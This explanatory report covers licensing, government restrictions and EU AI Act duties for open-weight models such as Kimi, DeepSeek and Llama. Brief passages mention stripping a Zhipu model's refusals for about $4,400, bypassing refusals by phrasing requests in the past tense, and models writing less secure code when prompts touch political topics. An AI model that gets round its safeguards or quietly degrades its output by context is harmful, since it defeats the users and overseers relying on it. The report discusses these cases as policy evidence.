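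Judge Alsup said he wasn't concerned with contracts that two sophisticated parties negotiate. Moonshot AI might fail to enforce the hosting clause in its Kimi K3 licence against a cloud company that had never signed anything. Once a company like Amazon has signed a revenue-sharing deal, though, Moonshot AI has an ordinary commercial contract, which is about the strongest position a developer can be in. The clause may therefore be more useful for bringing companies to negotiate than for suing those that haven't signed.

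Newman and Sawicki (2026) are more worried, and argue in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that AI companies can use their terms to opt out of existing legal rules. This doesn't really conflict with Henderson and Lemley's doubts, because Newman and Sawicki describe products whose users must agree to the terms before they get access. The provider of a hosted model controls access, so its terms have practical force whether or not a court would enforce them, but a copy of an open-weight model is always available from someone who doesn't require agreement.

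### Trade secrets, trademarks and hacking laws

Trade secret law protects information only while it is secret, so a developer loses that protection for a model's weights when it publishes them. The law also allows people to reverse-engineer something they obtained lawfully. A developer can still protect what it kept back, such as the training data. Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, so the model might have had some protection before it leaked, but Meta used copyright notices against the leaked copies.

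Trademark rights don't depend on who owns the weights. Moonshot AI could act against a host that sold some other model as "Kimi", or perhaps one that compressed Kimi so heavily that customers got something quite different. But trademark law is much less useful for making people use a name.

The US Supreme Court decided a similar case, *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, in 2003. Dastar had copied an old television series whose copyright had expired, edited it and sold it as its own work without crediting the makers. The Court found no trademark violation, because Dastar had itself produced the tapes it sold. If copyright does not protect model weights, a company that retrains an open model and sells it under a new name would probably make the same argument.

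Henderson and Lemley also argue that two federal laws developers might turn to would not help them. The ban on breaking digital locks protects controls on access to copyrighted works, and a model's trained refusals hardly count as such controls. People can get around them by accident, for instance by putting a request in the past tense. The law against computer hacking covers getting into systems without permission, so it does not apply to a file on one's own server. A tester who breaks the clause against bypassing safeguards in Amazon's Ergo licence therefore probably risks no more than a contract claim.

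### Why developers haven't sued

In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its terms of use, although people were breaking them openly. Stable Diffusion's terms forbid using it to harass people, but people used it to make fake sexual images of real women. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than the developer, eventually sued the operators of websites that made such images. In August 2026, Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on copyright in weights. A month later, the study of Kurdish speech models noted that no court had decided what counts as a derivative of a model.

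Cost is one reason not to sue, though the largest developers can afford lawyers. Another is the risk of losing. If Meta sued someone over Llama and lost on copyright, every other user of a restricted model would learn that they could probably ignore much of its licence, whereas an untested clause at least makes careful companies hesitate.

Developers that sued to enforce their terms would also look hypocritical in court, because most of them trained on web pages without permission, often against the sites' terms, and defend this as fair use. They benefit when judges refuse to enforce website terms, so a developer that won a case over its own terms could help the people suing it.

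A developer's best test case would be a rich company that clicked to accept a research-only licence and then put the model into a paid product. Even then, the developer would first have to find out, and the company would probably settle.

### Enforcement without a court

Developers and hubs have other ways to pressure people who ignore a licence, but most of these methods work only on companies with a reputation or business relationship to lose.

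In March 2023 Meta asked GitHub and other sites to remove unofficial copies of LLaMA. It gave up as the copies spread and uploaders began to object. Under US law, a site can restore a file after an objection unless the complainant goes to court, so a developer that wants to avoid a ruling on copyright has little power to keep a contested copy offline.

Hubs can also remove models under their own rules. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a model fine-tuned to sing in the voice of Xi Jinping. Staff cited the licence of one component used to build the model and said the uploader was using it for political purposes. So a hub can enforce a licence term several steps down the chain if it chooses to. Hubs seem to do this rarely. Hugging Face's public list showed ten takedown requests from governments and companies as of November 2023, and the thousands of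 models with looser licences than their parent models suggest that it mostly leaves those alone.

Warning uploaders about licence labels would take less work than takedowns. If someone labels a Gemma derivative "MIT", the hub often already has the base model on record and could prompt the uploader to check the label. Ajibode and colleagues suggest using their predictions to fill in labels at upload. Some uploaders would ignore the warning, but many probably never thought about the licence.

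A developer can't take back weights it has released, but it can choose whom to help with the next release. A host that ignored the Kimi K3 licence could lose its early access to Moonshot AI's new models and its chance of becoming a certified partner. It could still download each new model on release day, so it would fall behind by days or weeks. That delay would matter to a company that competes to offer new models first, but not to an anonymous uploader.

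Large customers often ask a supplier which models its product contains, and a company buying a start-up will ask too. Their lawyers may object to a licence term even if they doubt it would hold up in court. Replacing a model with a doubtful licence is usually cheaper than arguing about it, so the supplier has to replace it or get permission. A clause that a judge might refuse to enforce can therefore still stop a bank from using a model, though hobbyists may ignore it.

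Reviewers often rely too heavily on licence labels. A lawyer who checks Heron-Claims and sees "Apache 2.0" may stop there. It is safer to trace a model back to its first base model, read the licence file at each step, and ask the supplier for a written promise if the model's history can't be fully traced.

**Public exposure.** Someone may notice which model a product runs on and post about it. This happened to Cursor, the coding tool.

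### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, its own coding model, with a blog post that didn't mention Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model that Composer 2 was built on. A developer called Fynn then found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's API responses and posted it on X. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed it. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said future announcements would be clearer about where the models came from.

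The licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products that earn more than $20 million a month to display the model's name. Cursor was reportedly earning about $2 billion a year, roughly eight times that threshold. Robinson's figure for Cursor's further training doesn't change this, because the clause makes no exception for heavily retrained models. On the public licence alone, Cursor should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" in its interface.

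But Cursor may not have been relying on the public licence. On 20 March Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation, and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". A developer can waive its own terms, so the partnership may have replaced the naming duty with something else. Neither company published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke its terms or was only less than open with its customers.

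Without the partnership, Moonshot AI would have had to show that it owned a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful in the United States. It might have had no contract with Cursor, which got the model through Fireworks and may never have accepted Moonshot AI's licence. A trademark claim would have run into the *Dastar* problem, because Cursor hadn't used the Kimi name at all. Moonshot AI would have had a poor legal case against one of the most prominent users of its model, but a post on X got it public credit within days.

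Exposure worked partly because of luck. Cursor had left the identifier in its API responses, and its customers are programmers, who look at such things and care about them. An insurer's claims tool could run on a relabelled model for years without anyone noticing. Cursor is also famous, and few people would have shared a post about an unknown start-up.

The episode doesn't seem to have hurt Cursor much. On 18 May it released Composer 2.5, also built on Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Under the Kimi K3 licence, which came out two months later, a company in Cursor's position wouldn't have to show the name if its host was a certified partner.

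## Which released models may governments and their contractors use?

An American company with no government work may use any Chinese open-weight model whose licence permits it, but a defence contractor may not use DeepSeek's models on its defence work. In 2026 Congress considered bills that would extend this ban to more developers and agencies. Other governments have also banned DeepSeek, but many of their rules cover only its app.

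### An app, a hosted service and a file

The name DeepSeek can refer to a chat app, an API or the model weights. The app and the API send users' text to DeepSeek's servers in China, but DeepSeek receives no data when an agency runs the weights itself or buys access from an American host.

The main reason to ban the app and the API is that officials might send confidential documents to China. A ban on the weights needs a different reason, such as a worry that the model gives slanted answers, writes insecure code or is easy to trick. Testing can detect some of these faults.

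SecurityWeek reported that several American states and some federal agencies had banned DeepSeek on government devices. Texas, New York and Virginia did so in early 2025. A device ban keeps the app off an official's phone but may not stop a state university from running the weights on a server. The Texas law on banned apps lets agencies make exceptions for law enforcement and information security, so a security team could probably still reverse-engineer the app.

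Other countries differ mainly in how they treat the weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, which affected the app but not downloaded models. A few days later, Australia told its departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems. "Products" could easily include the weights, so a government laboratory there should get written clearance before testing even an offline copy.

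The Czech government banned DeepSeek in public administration in July 2025, but its cyber agency's warning did not cover open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, if their code is open to inspection. This seems the most sensible of these rules, because it bans the data transfer but still allows testing and ordinary use. However, it does not address the risk of a model writing insecure code.

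| Rule | App | DeepSeek's own API | Weights on the agency's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence law (December 2025) | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| US state device bans (from early 2025) | Banned on state devices | Depends on the order | Usually outside the ban |
| Australia (February 2025) | Banned | Banned | Probably banned |
| Czech Republic (July 2025) | Banned | Banned | Outside the warning if run locally |

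### The American defence ban

The strictest American rule is Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for 2026, the yearly law that sets policy for the Department of Defense. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text, which treats two groups of developers differently.

The first group is DeepSeek; High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it; anything High Flyer owns, funds or supports; and any company in which High Flyer has at least a 20% stake. The department had 30 days to remove their AI from its systems and devices. Contractors may not use it "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department.

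The second group is much larger and includes any AI company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, any company under those countries' unmitigated control, and any on certain government lists. For these companies, Congress told the Secretary of Defense only to "consider issuing" guidance against those the Secretary finds to be a national security risk. If the Secretary issues guidance, contractors have to follow it too. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax could therefore be banned, but the law itself doesn't ban them.

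Summaries of the law tend to overstate its ban. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a ban on AI from all four countries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) does much the same. A contractor that relied on either might drop a Qwen model it was still allowed to use. Before deciding, it should ask its contracting officer whether any guidance exists.

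The ban covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek, including the small distilled models that DeepSeek made from Llama and Qwen weights, even when the base model is American. It is less clear whether the ban covers models that other companies make from DeepSeek's weights. In 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese censorship and published the result as R1 1776. The law also covers "successor" AI, but that word more naturally means DeepSeek's next model than another company's version of an existing one.

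Testing isn't automatically exempt, but the Secretary may waive the ban case by case for "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security". The Secretary may also grant waivers for counterterrorism and other military operations, mission-critical functions and "scientifically valid research". A Navy laboratory that wants to test whether DeepSeek V4 writes insecure code therefore needs a waiver first. CAISI could test the same model without one because it is part of the Commerce Department.

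According to the Congressional Research Service, a separate section of the act directs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines requiring intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek and its successors from their systems.

### Civilian agencies

Congress has been slower to act on civilian agencies. In 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk reports that the bill would stop agencies from using AI from companies like DeepSeek without approval from Congress and the White House budget office. SecurityWeek reports that it has exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

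Contract terms can have the same effect as a law. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, proposed a clause that would limit suppliers to American AI systems. For a software firm that builds on Qwen, the clause would matter more than the defence law, because far more companies sell to civilian agencies than to the military.

A July 2025 executive order also requires federal contracts for language models to include commitments to truthfulness and ideological neutrality, whether the model is American or Chinese. A supplier that builds on downloaded weights has to make these commitments about a model that someone else trained, usually without a matching commitment from the developer.

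### What Washington decided in the summer of 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in July restarted an argument about whether to restrict Chinese models for everyone. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, lists four earlier ideas that had come to nothing:

- putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions
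- official warnings about Chinese models from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office
- an executive order making American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches
- Commerce Department rules against Chinese open models under its powers over technology supply chains

Officials worried about innovation had blocked these, but some had since left. Those who remained reportedly preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually, through procurement rules, the threat of an Entity List entry and publicity about security flaws. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

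On 4 August officials told AI companies their decisions on a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Open models would be exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Chinese news site Guancha, citing Bloomberg, said the exemption included Chinese models. It called this a defeat for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

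Around the same time, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Dell, IBM and Meta, signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early. Google, xAI and Anthropic didn't sign. Most of the companies on both sides had a financial interest. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running open models, and Anthropic sells a closed alternative.

Under the exemption, an American laboratory that keeps its weights private is asked to do more than a Chinese one that publishes them. This looks odd, but a voluntary scheme couldn't have made Moonshot AI submit a model, and the government can test published weights without the developer's permission. However, the government loses the chance to find a problem before release, the only time when the developer could still withhold the weights.

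Mozilla is right that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" over the summer as far as ordinary commercial use is concerned, but Congress was still working on rules for government use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals as they stood in mid-October.

The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would stop all federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", and from buying software that relies on those models. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The security research exception is broader than the defence waiver, but it may not cover an agency that only wants to compare how well models summarise letters.

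The Senate's version of the next defence act goes further for the military. Section 1651 would replace "consider issuing" with a requirement to issue guidance against models from developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai). The section would also cover models "substantially derived" from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

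Take Lorne, an invented firm that makes pumps for the Navy and for ferry companies:

| What Lorne does | Defence law of December 2025 | Senate proposal, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Searches Navy manuals with DeepSeek V4-Pro, offline | Banned | Banned |
| Searches ferry manuals with the same model | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Searches Navy manuals with Kimi K3 | Allowed, unless guidance forbids it | Banned |
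| Writes Navy software with Cursor's Composer 2.5 | Probably allowed | Probably banned |
| Tests DeepSeek V4-Pro for the Navy | Waiver needed | Depends on the final text |

"Substantially" would be hard to apply to Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. The Kimi base may account for only about a quarter of the computing, as Cursor said of Composer 2, but the model wouldn't exist without it. Lorne would also have to know which model Composer is built on, and Cursor didn't mention the Kimi base when it launched Composer 2.

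### The House report of 20 November

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. The report is the work of the two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, and does not change the law. The investigation began in April, when the committees sent their first letters, according to the press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

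The most useful evidence comes from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, all of which the committees questioned. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 customer conversations a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to non-trivial use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

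The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove, because people can copy, change and rename them until nobody knows where they came from.

The committees' own evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash estimated that it could need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most other uses almost immediately. No carrier could have replaced its radio masts that fast. Huawei also had to maintain and update its equipment, whereas Alibaba can't reach a Qwen model on an American server. The chairmen's concern about tracing is better supported, since many models on the hubs have missing or wrong labels. Their proposed "AI bill of materials", a list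 of the models inside a product, would make tracing easier even if Congress banned nothing.

The committees also point to dangerous capabilities. They report that someone cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks by an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These cases are alarming but have little to do with procurement. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts wouldn't have slowed the attacker, and the banks' defenders might have wanted the same model to test their systems.

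The better argument for a procurement ban is that a model could behave differently in situations its testers didn't think to try. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. A contractor that tested such a model only on ordinary programming tasks would have missed this. But outsiders found the fault by testing, which was possible partly because the weights were public.

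The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Bot Mutiny adds that the federal bar would also cover government systems and would come with a narrow waiver process. The scope of that process matters to researchers because the report also recommends that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically, which it can't do if each test has to wait for a waiver.

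The ban on contract work would probably not affect Airbnb's support assistant or DoorDash's delivery software, since neither is federal contract work. It might affect Cursor, the third case study, because Cursor's customers include programmers at companies that do such work.

The chairmen also want a cheaper American alternative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they asked the president to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to tell agencies to use those developers' products. This is more likely than warnings to change what companies do, because companies use Chinese models for being capable, cheaper and easier to customise, as the chairmen accepted in a July letter (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

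Garbarino and Moolenaar got few direct replies, and the three companies didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 collected reactions to the plan in *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026) (roughly, "To stop technological infiltration, the Trump administration plans to make US companies disclose whether they use Chinese AI models"). Airbnb said that the great majority of its AI relied on American models, and that any Chinese ones were open versions from approved American providers. The Chinese embassy objected to politicizing trade and technology.

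### Would a contract with Moonshot AI make a ban easier?

The government can refuse to buy a product for almost any reason, but stopping private companies from using a model is harder. Interconnected argues that the hosting clause in the Kimi K3 licence has made it easier. The argument has three steps:

1. A company that just downloads a model may be beyond the government's reach.
2. A large host now has to sign an agreement with Moonshot AI, and signing is a transaction.
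3. The government has established powers to block transactions with foreign companies.

Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would let the government prohibit a plain download, because it could count as an exempt transfer of "information". Sanctions and the Commerce Department's technology rules rest mainly on a 1977 law on emergency economic powers. Congress later exempted information and informational materials from that law, whatever the medium. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Harrell isn't against controls in general, and in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (2025) he called for a more systematic framework to manage the risks of Chinese software.

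The counterargument is that weights are more like a machine than a film or a newspaper, since people download them to do work, not to read them. Henderson and Lemley use the same point to argue that copyright doesn't cover weights, so a developer could find it awkward to claim both copyright and the information exemption. The government might also cite its recent use of export controls on Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes those controls and a lawsuit by a customer with employees in Canada, who argued in part that they exceeded the government's authority. That case concerns a closed model leaving the country, so it wouldn't decide whether Americans may download an open one. Harrell's doubt seems reasonable, but no court has settled the question for weights.

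The second step is mostly right, though signing a contract matters for a slightly different reason. The Commerce Department's rules define a transaction broadly enough to include installing or using foreign technology, so a host might be making one even without a contract. A contract weakens the host's defence, because paying Moonshot AI a share of revenue or getting its engineers' help isn't receiving information. The rules also require a foreign interest in the property concerned, and a contract supplies one. Without a contract, the government would have to show that Moonshot AI has an interest in a file anyone can copy, and American copyright law may give the company none.

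The third step depends on which power the government uses:

| Power | Could it stop a host's agreement with Moonshot AI? | Could it stop a plain download? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sanctions | Yes | Doubtful, because of the information exemption |
| Commerce Department technology rules | Probably, after finding a security risk | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Entity List | Not by itself | No |
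| A new act of Congress | Yes | Probably, if it survives a free speech challenge |

The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, not what they may receive from it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Cloudflare still hosts its GLM-5.3. The largest clouds must pass Zhipu's security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially. If the review requires them to send Zhipu unpublished technical details of their systems, they could need an export licence.

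As the last row shows, the argument doesn't cover acts of Congress, because the information exemption restricts only the president's emergency powers. Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A law against Chinese weights would raise different free speech questions, especially for researchers, but it wouldn't depend on whether anyone had signed a contract with Moonshot AI.

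Blocking the agreements would affect only the companies that need one. A small host under the revenue threshold could carry on, and so could a bank running K3 for its own staff. A large cloud would have to drop K3 or host it in breach of the licence, which a sanctioned company would struggle to enforce in an American court. Most large clouds would surely drop it, since they have other models to sell and a lot to lose. Many businesses buy their AI through these clouds, so K3's American sales could fall sharply even though the weights remained free to download.

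Interconnected's conclusion, "With revenue comes regulability", therefore holds for the large hosts. DeepSeek's MIT-licensed V4-Pro gives the government no similar way to regulate it because nobody has to sign an agreement. Cooley advises companies to investigate a model's foreign origin rather than reject the model because of it. A company that depends on K3 through a large cloud provider should at least know how it would switch.

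### When the developer forbids military use

A developer's terms can keep a government from using a model it wants. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama forbids military and espionage uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta said this broke its terms, but it couldn't take the model back. A few days later the company announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

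Meta's newer Muse Spark Open also rules out military use, and a contractor shouldn't assume that the Llama exception carries over. A military buyer has to check both the licence and the law, and they often disagree:

| Model | Does the licence allow military use? | Does Section 1532 allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Yes, unless guidance forbids it |
| MiniMax M3 | No | Yes, unless guidance forbids it |
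| Muse Spark Open | No, unless Meta agrees | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | Yes | Yes |

A developer would have little power to enforce its policy against the American government. Even if copyright covers weights, federal law lets the copyright owner claim money from the government but not get a court order to stop the use. The same rule protects contractors who act with the government's consent. An agency would normally respect the licence anyway, because its lawyers expect it to and it may want the developer's help later.

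The provider of a closed model can refuse access. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. An open-weight developer with the same objections couldn't cut off a model that the Pentagon was already running on its own servers.

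Open-weight models with permissive licences suit a government that doesn't want to depend on a supplier's approval. A clause that the General Services Administration proposed in March would have required suppliers to let the government use their AI for any lawful purpose. A supplier could promise that for a product built on Muse Glimmer, since Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict uses, but not for one built on Muse Spark Open, because Meta restricts that model's use and only Meta can lift the restriction.

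## Who is legally responsible once others deploy a released model?

In the EU, a developer that releases a model still has some legal duties for the model, and a company that builds a product on it is responsible for the product. Firms that only fine-tune or host the model often have no duties of their own under EU AI law. California and New York regulate only the developers of the very largest models. A licence can't change these duties, but it can affect which company pays when something goes wrong.

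### The developer's duties under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has put duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and first supplies it in the EU under their own name, even for free. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) counts uploading a model to a public hub as supplying it, and treats the developer who uploads it as the provider, not the hub. So Alder, the invented developer of Heron, became a provider when it put Heron on Hugging Face, wherever Alder is based.

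A provider has four main duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who ask for it
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

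A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Free and open-source releases are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties, because lawmakers thought such releases were already transparent. The other two duties still apply, since a weights file reveals little about the training data.

A developer can avoid being the provider if it excludes the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". A company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. MiniMax's licence for its H3 video model excludes the EU, but MiniMax probably remains the provider because it still sells H3 there through its API, which counts as supplying it. Meta probably also remains the provider of the Llama 3.2 versions that handle images, because its licence lets Europeans use products that others have built with them.

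### Which licences qualify for the exemption

To qualify, a licence must let people freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: a restriction to non-commercial or research use, a ban on distribution, a threshold on the number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Most of the custom licences that developers adopted in 2025 and 2026 contain at least one of these terms.

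Revenue thresholds aren't among the four examples, but under the guidelines, models that the developer monetises also don't qualify for the exemption. Monetisation includes a scheme that "requires payment for commercial usage or use over a certain scale". This fits Devstral 2, whose larger users have to buy a licence.

| Model and date | Condition in the licence | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
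| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | None beyond Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Very successful products must display the name | Probably |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | Non-commercial use only | No |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | Separate licence above 700 million users | No |
| Devstral 2 (December 2025) | No rights above $20 million monthly revenue | No |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Agreement for groups with a hosting business above $20 million | No |
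| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Security review for groups with a hosting business above $10 billion | Probably not |

Kimi K2's licence probably qualifies because the Commission accepts terms that ensure attribution, and displaying a name is a form of attribution. GLM-5.3 is the hardest case. The guidelines allow safety terms that restrict risky uses if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria, and Z.ai could argue that requiring a security review is such a term. But a group's total revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its hosting service is, and the licence doesn't specify what the review checks.

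The Commission's test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it doesn't require the training code and allows some limits on use. It is stricter about what a developer can ask for in return for access. If Alder released Heron under Apache 2.0 but made people give its sales team an email address before downloading, the Commission would treat the email address like a payment. Alder could still sell an optional hosted version.

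The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer that disagrees with them would have to persuade a court.

### Why the strongest models lose the exemption

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that being transparent and open source is not enough to excuse such a model from the rules. This seems right, since publishing a dangerous model makes it easier to study but not less dangerous.

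A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in large models is only some of them. Moonshot AI reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, under a third of the threshold. Cornelißen reports that Amazon's Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after about 30 trillion tokens. Several developers have reported training on at least that many. These estimates leave out the compute for later stages of training, which also counts toward the threshold.

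Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. They must also notify the Commission and report serious incidents.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can use evidence such as benchmark scores to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the provider's duties apply while the Commission decides. This argument is plausible for open-weight developers, because their best models trail the best closed ones by several months. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for exempting any provider's model.

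The exemption therefore matters mainly to developers of small and medium-sized models under permissive licences, who do not have to prepare two sets of documents or pay for a representative.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

The European Parliament and Council amended the EU's AI Act in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It mostly gives companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the regulation doesn't suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, and the regulation's text leaves the open-source exemption unchanged.

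The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, ask the provider to fix or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, therefore has another eight months, but Kimi K3 has had to comply since its release.

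Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission warns that those who don't follow it may get more requests for information and for access to test their models. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

The small firm that fine-tuned Heron created a new model, Heron-Claims, but in the Commission's view the firm is a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

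Suppose Heron is the same size as Kimi K2 and Alder trained it with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 10²⁴. The small firm trained Heron on 50,000 insurance letters of about 800 tokens each, going through them five times, for a total of 200 million tokens. At six operations per token for each of 32 billion active parameters, that took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The firm would have to do about 26,000 times as much training to become a provider.

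Modifiers often don't know how much computing the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. Suppose a Polish company trains Heron further on 500 billion tokens of Polish text, using about 10²³ operations. That is a tenth of the real threshold but three times the fixed one, so the company would be a provider only because Alder hadn't published its figure. The Act requires developers to record their training compute for regulators but not to tell modifiers, so a developer that wants people to build on its model should publish the number.

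Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only their own changes and training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

The guidelines say that few modifications may reach the threshold now, but Cursor's Composer 2 probably does. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing as training the Kimi base model did, or about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor is its provider in the EU.

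One objection to the compute test is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. The $4,400 job that removed most of a Zhipu model's refusals would fall far below any compute threshold, although it arguably changed the model's risk more than training on a trillion tokens of Polish text would. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat whoever ran the job as the provider, but a regulator would first have to identify them.

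The Commission's reasoning puts more of the burden on the developer. The Commission holds modifiers responsible for large changes because the original provider couldn't have foreseen their effect on systemic risk. That suggests the developer should foresee small changes, including the removal of its safety training with little compute. This standard is demanding for open weights, since a developer can't add a filter after release. Worst-case testing before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is probably the best way to meet it.

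### Putting the model into a high-risk system

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems cover high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit and setting prices for health insurance. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The company that develops such a system and sells it or uses it under its own name is its provider, even if another company made the underlying model. The provider must manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and check that the system complies before launch.

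Marlow's claims tool probably isn't high-risk, because it handles claims rather than setting prices. If Marlow used the same model to price health insurance, it would take on all of these duties.

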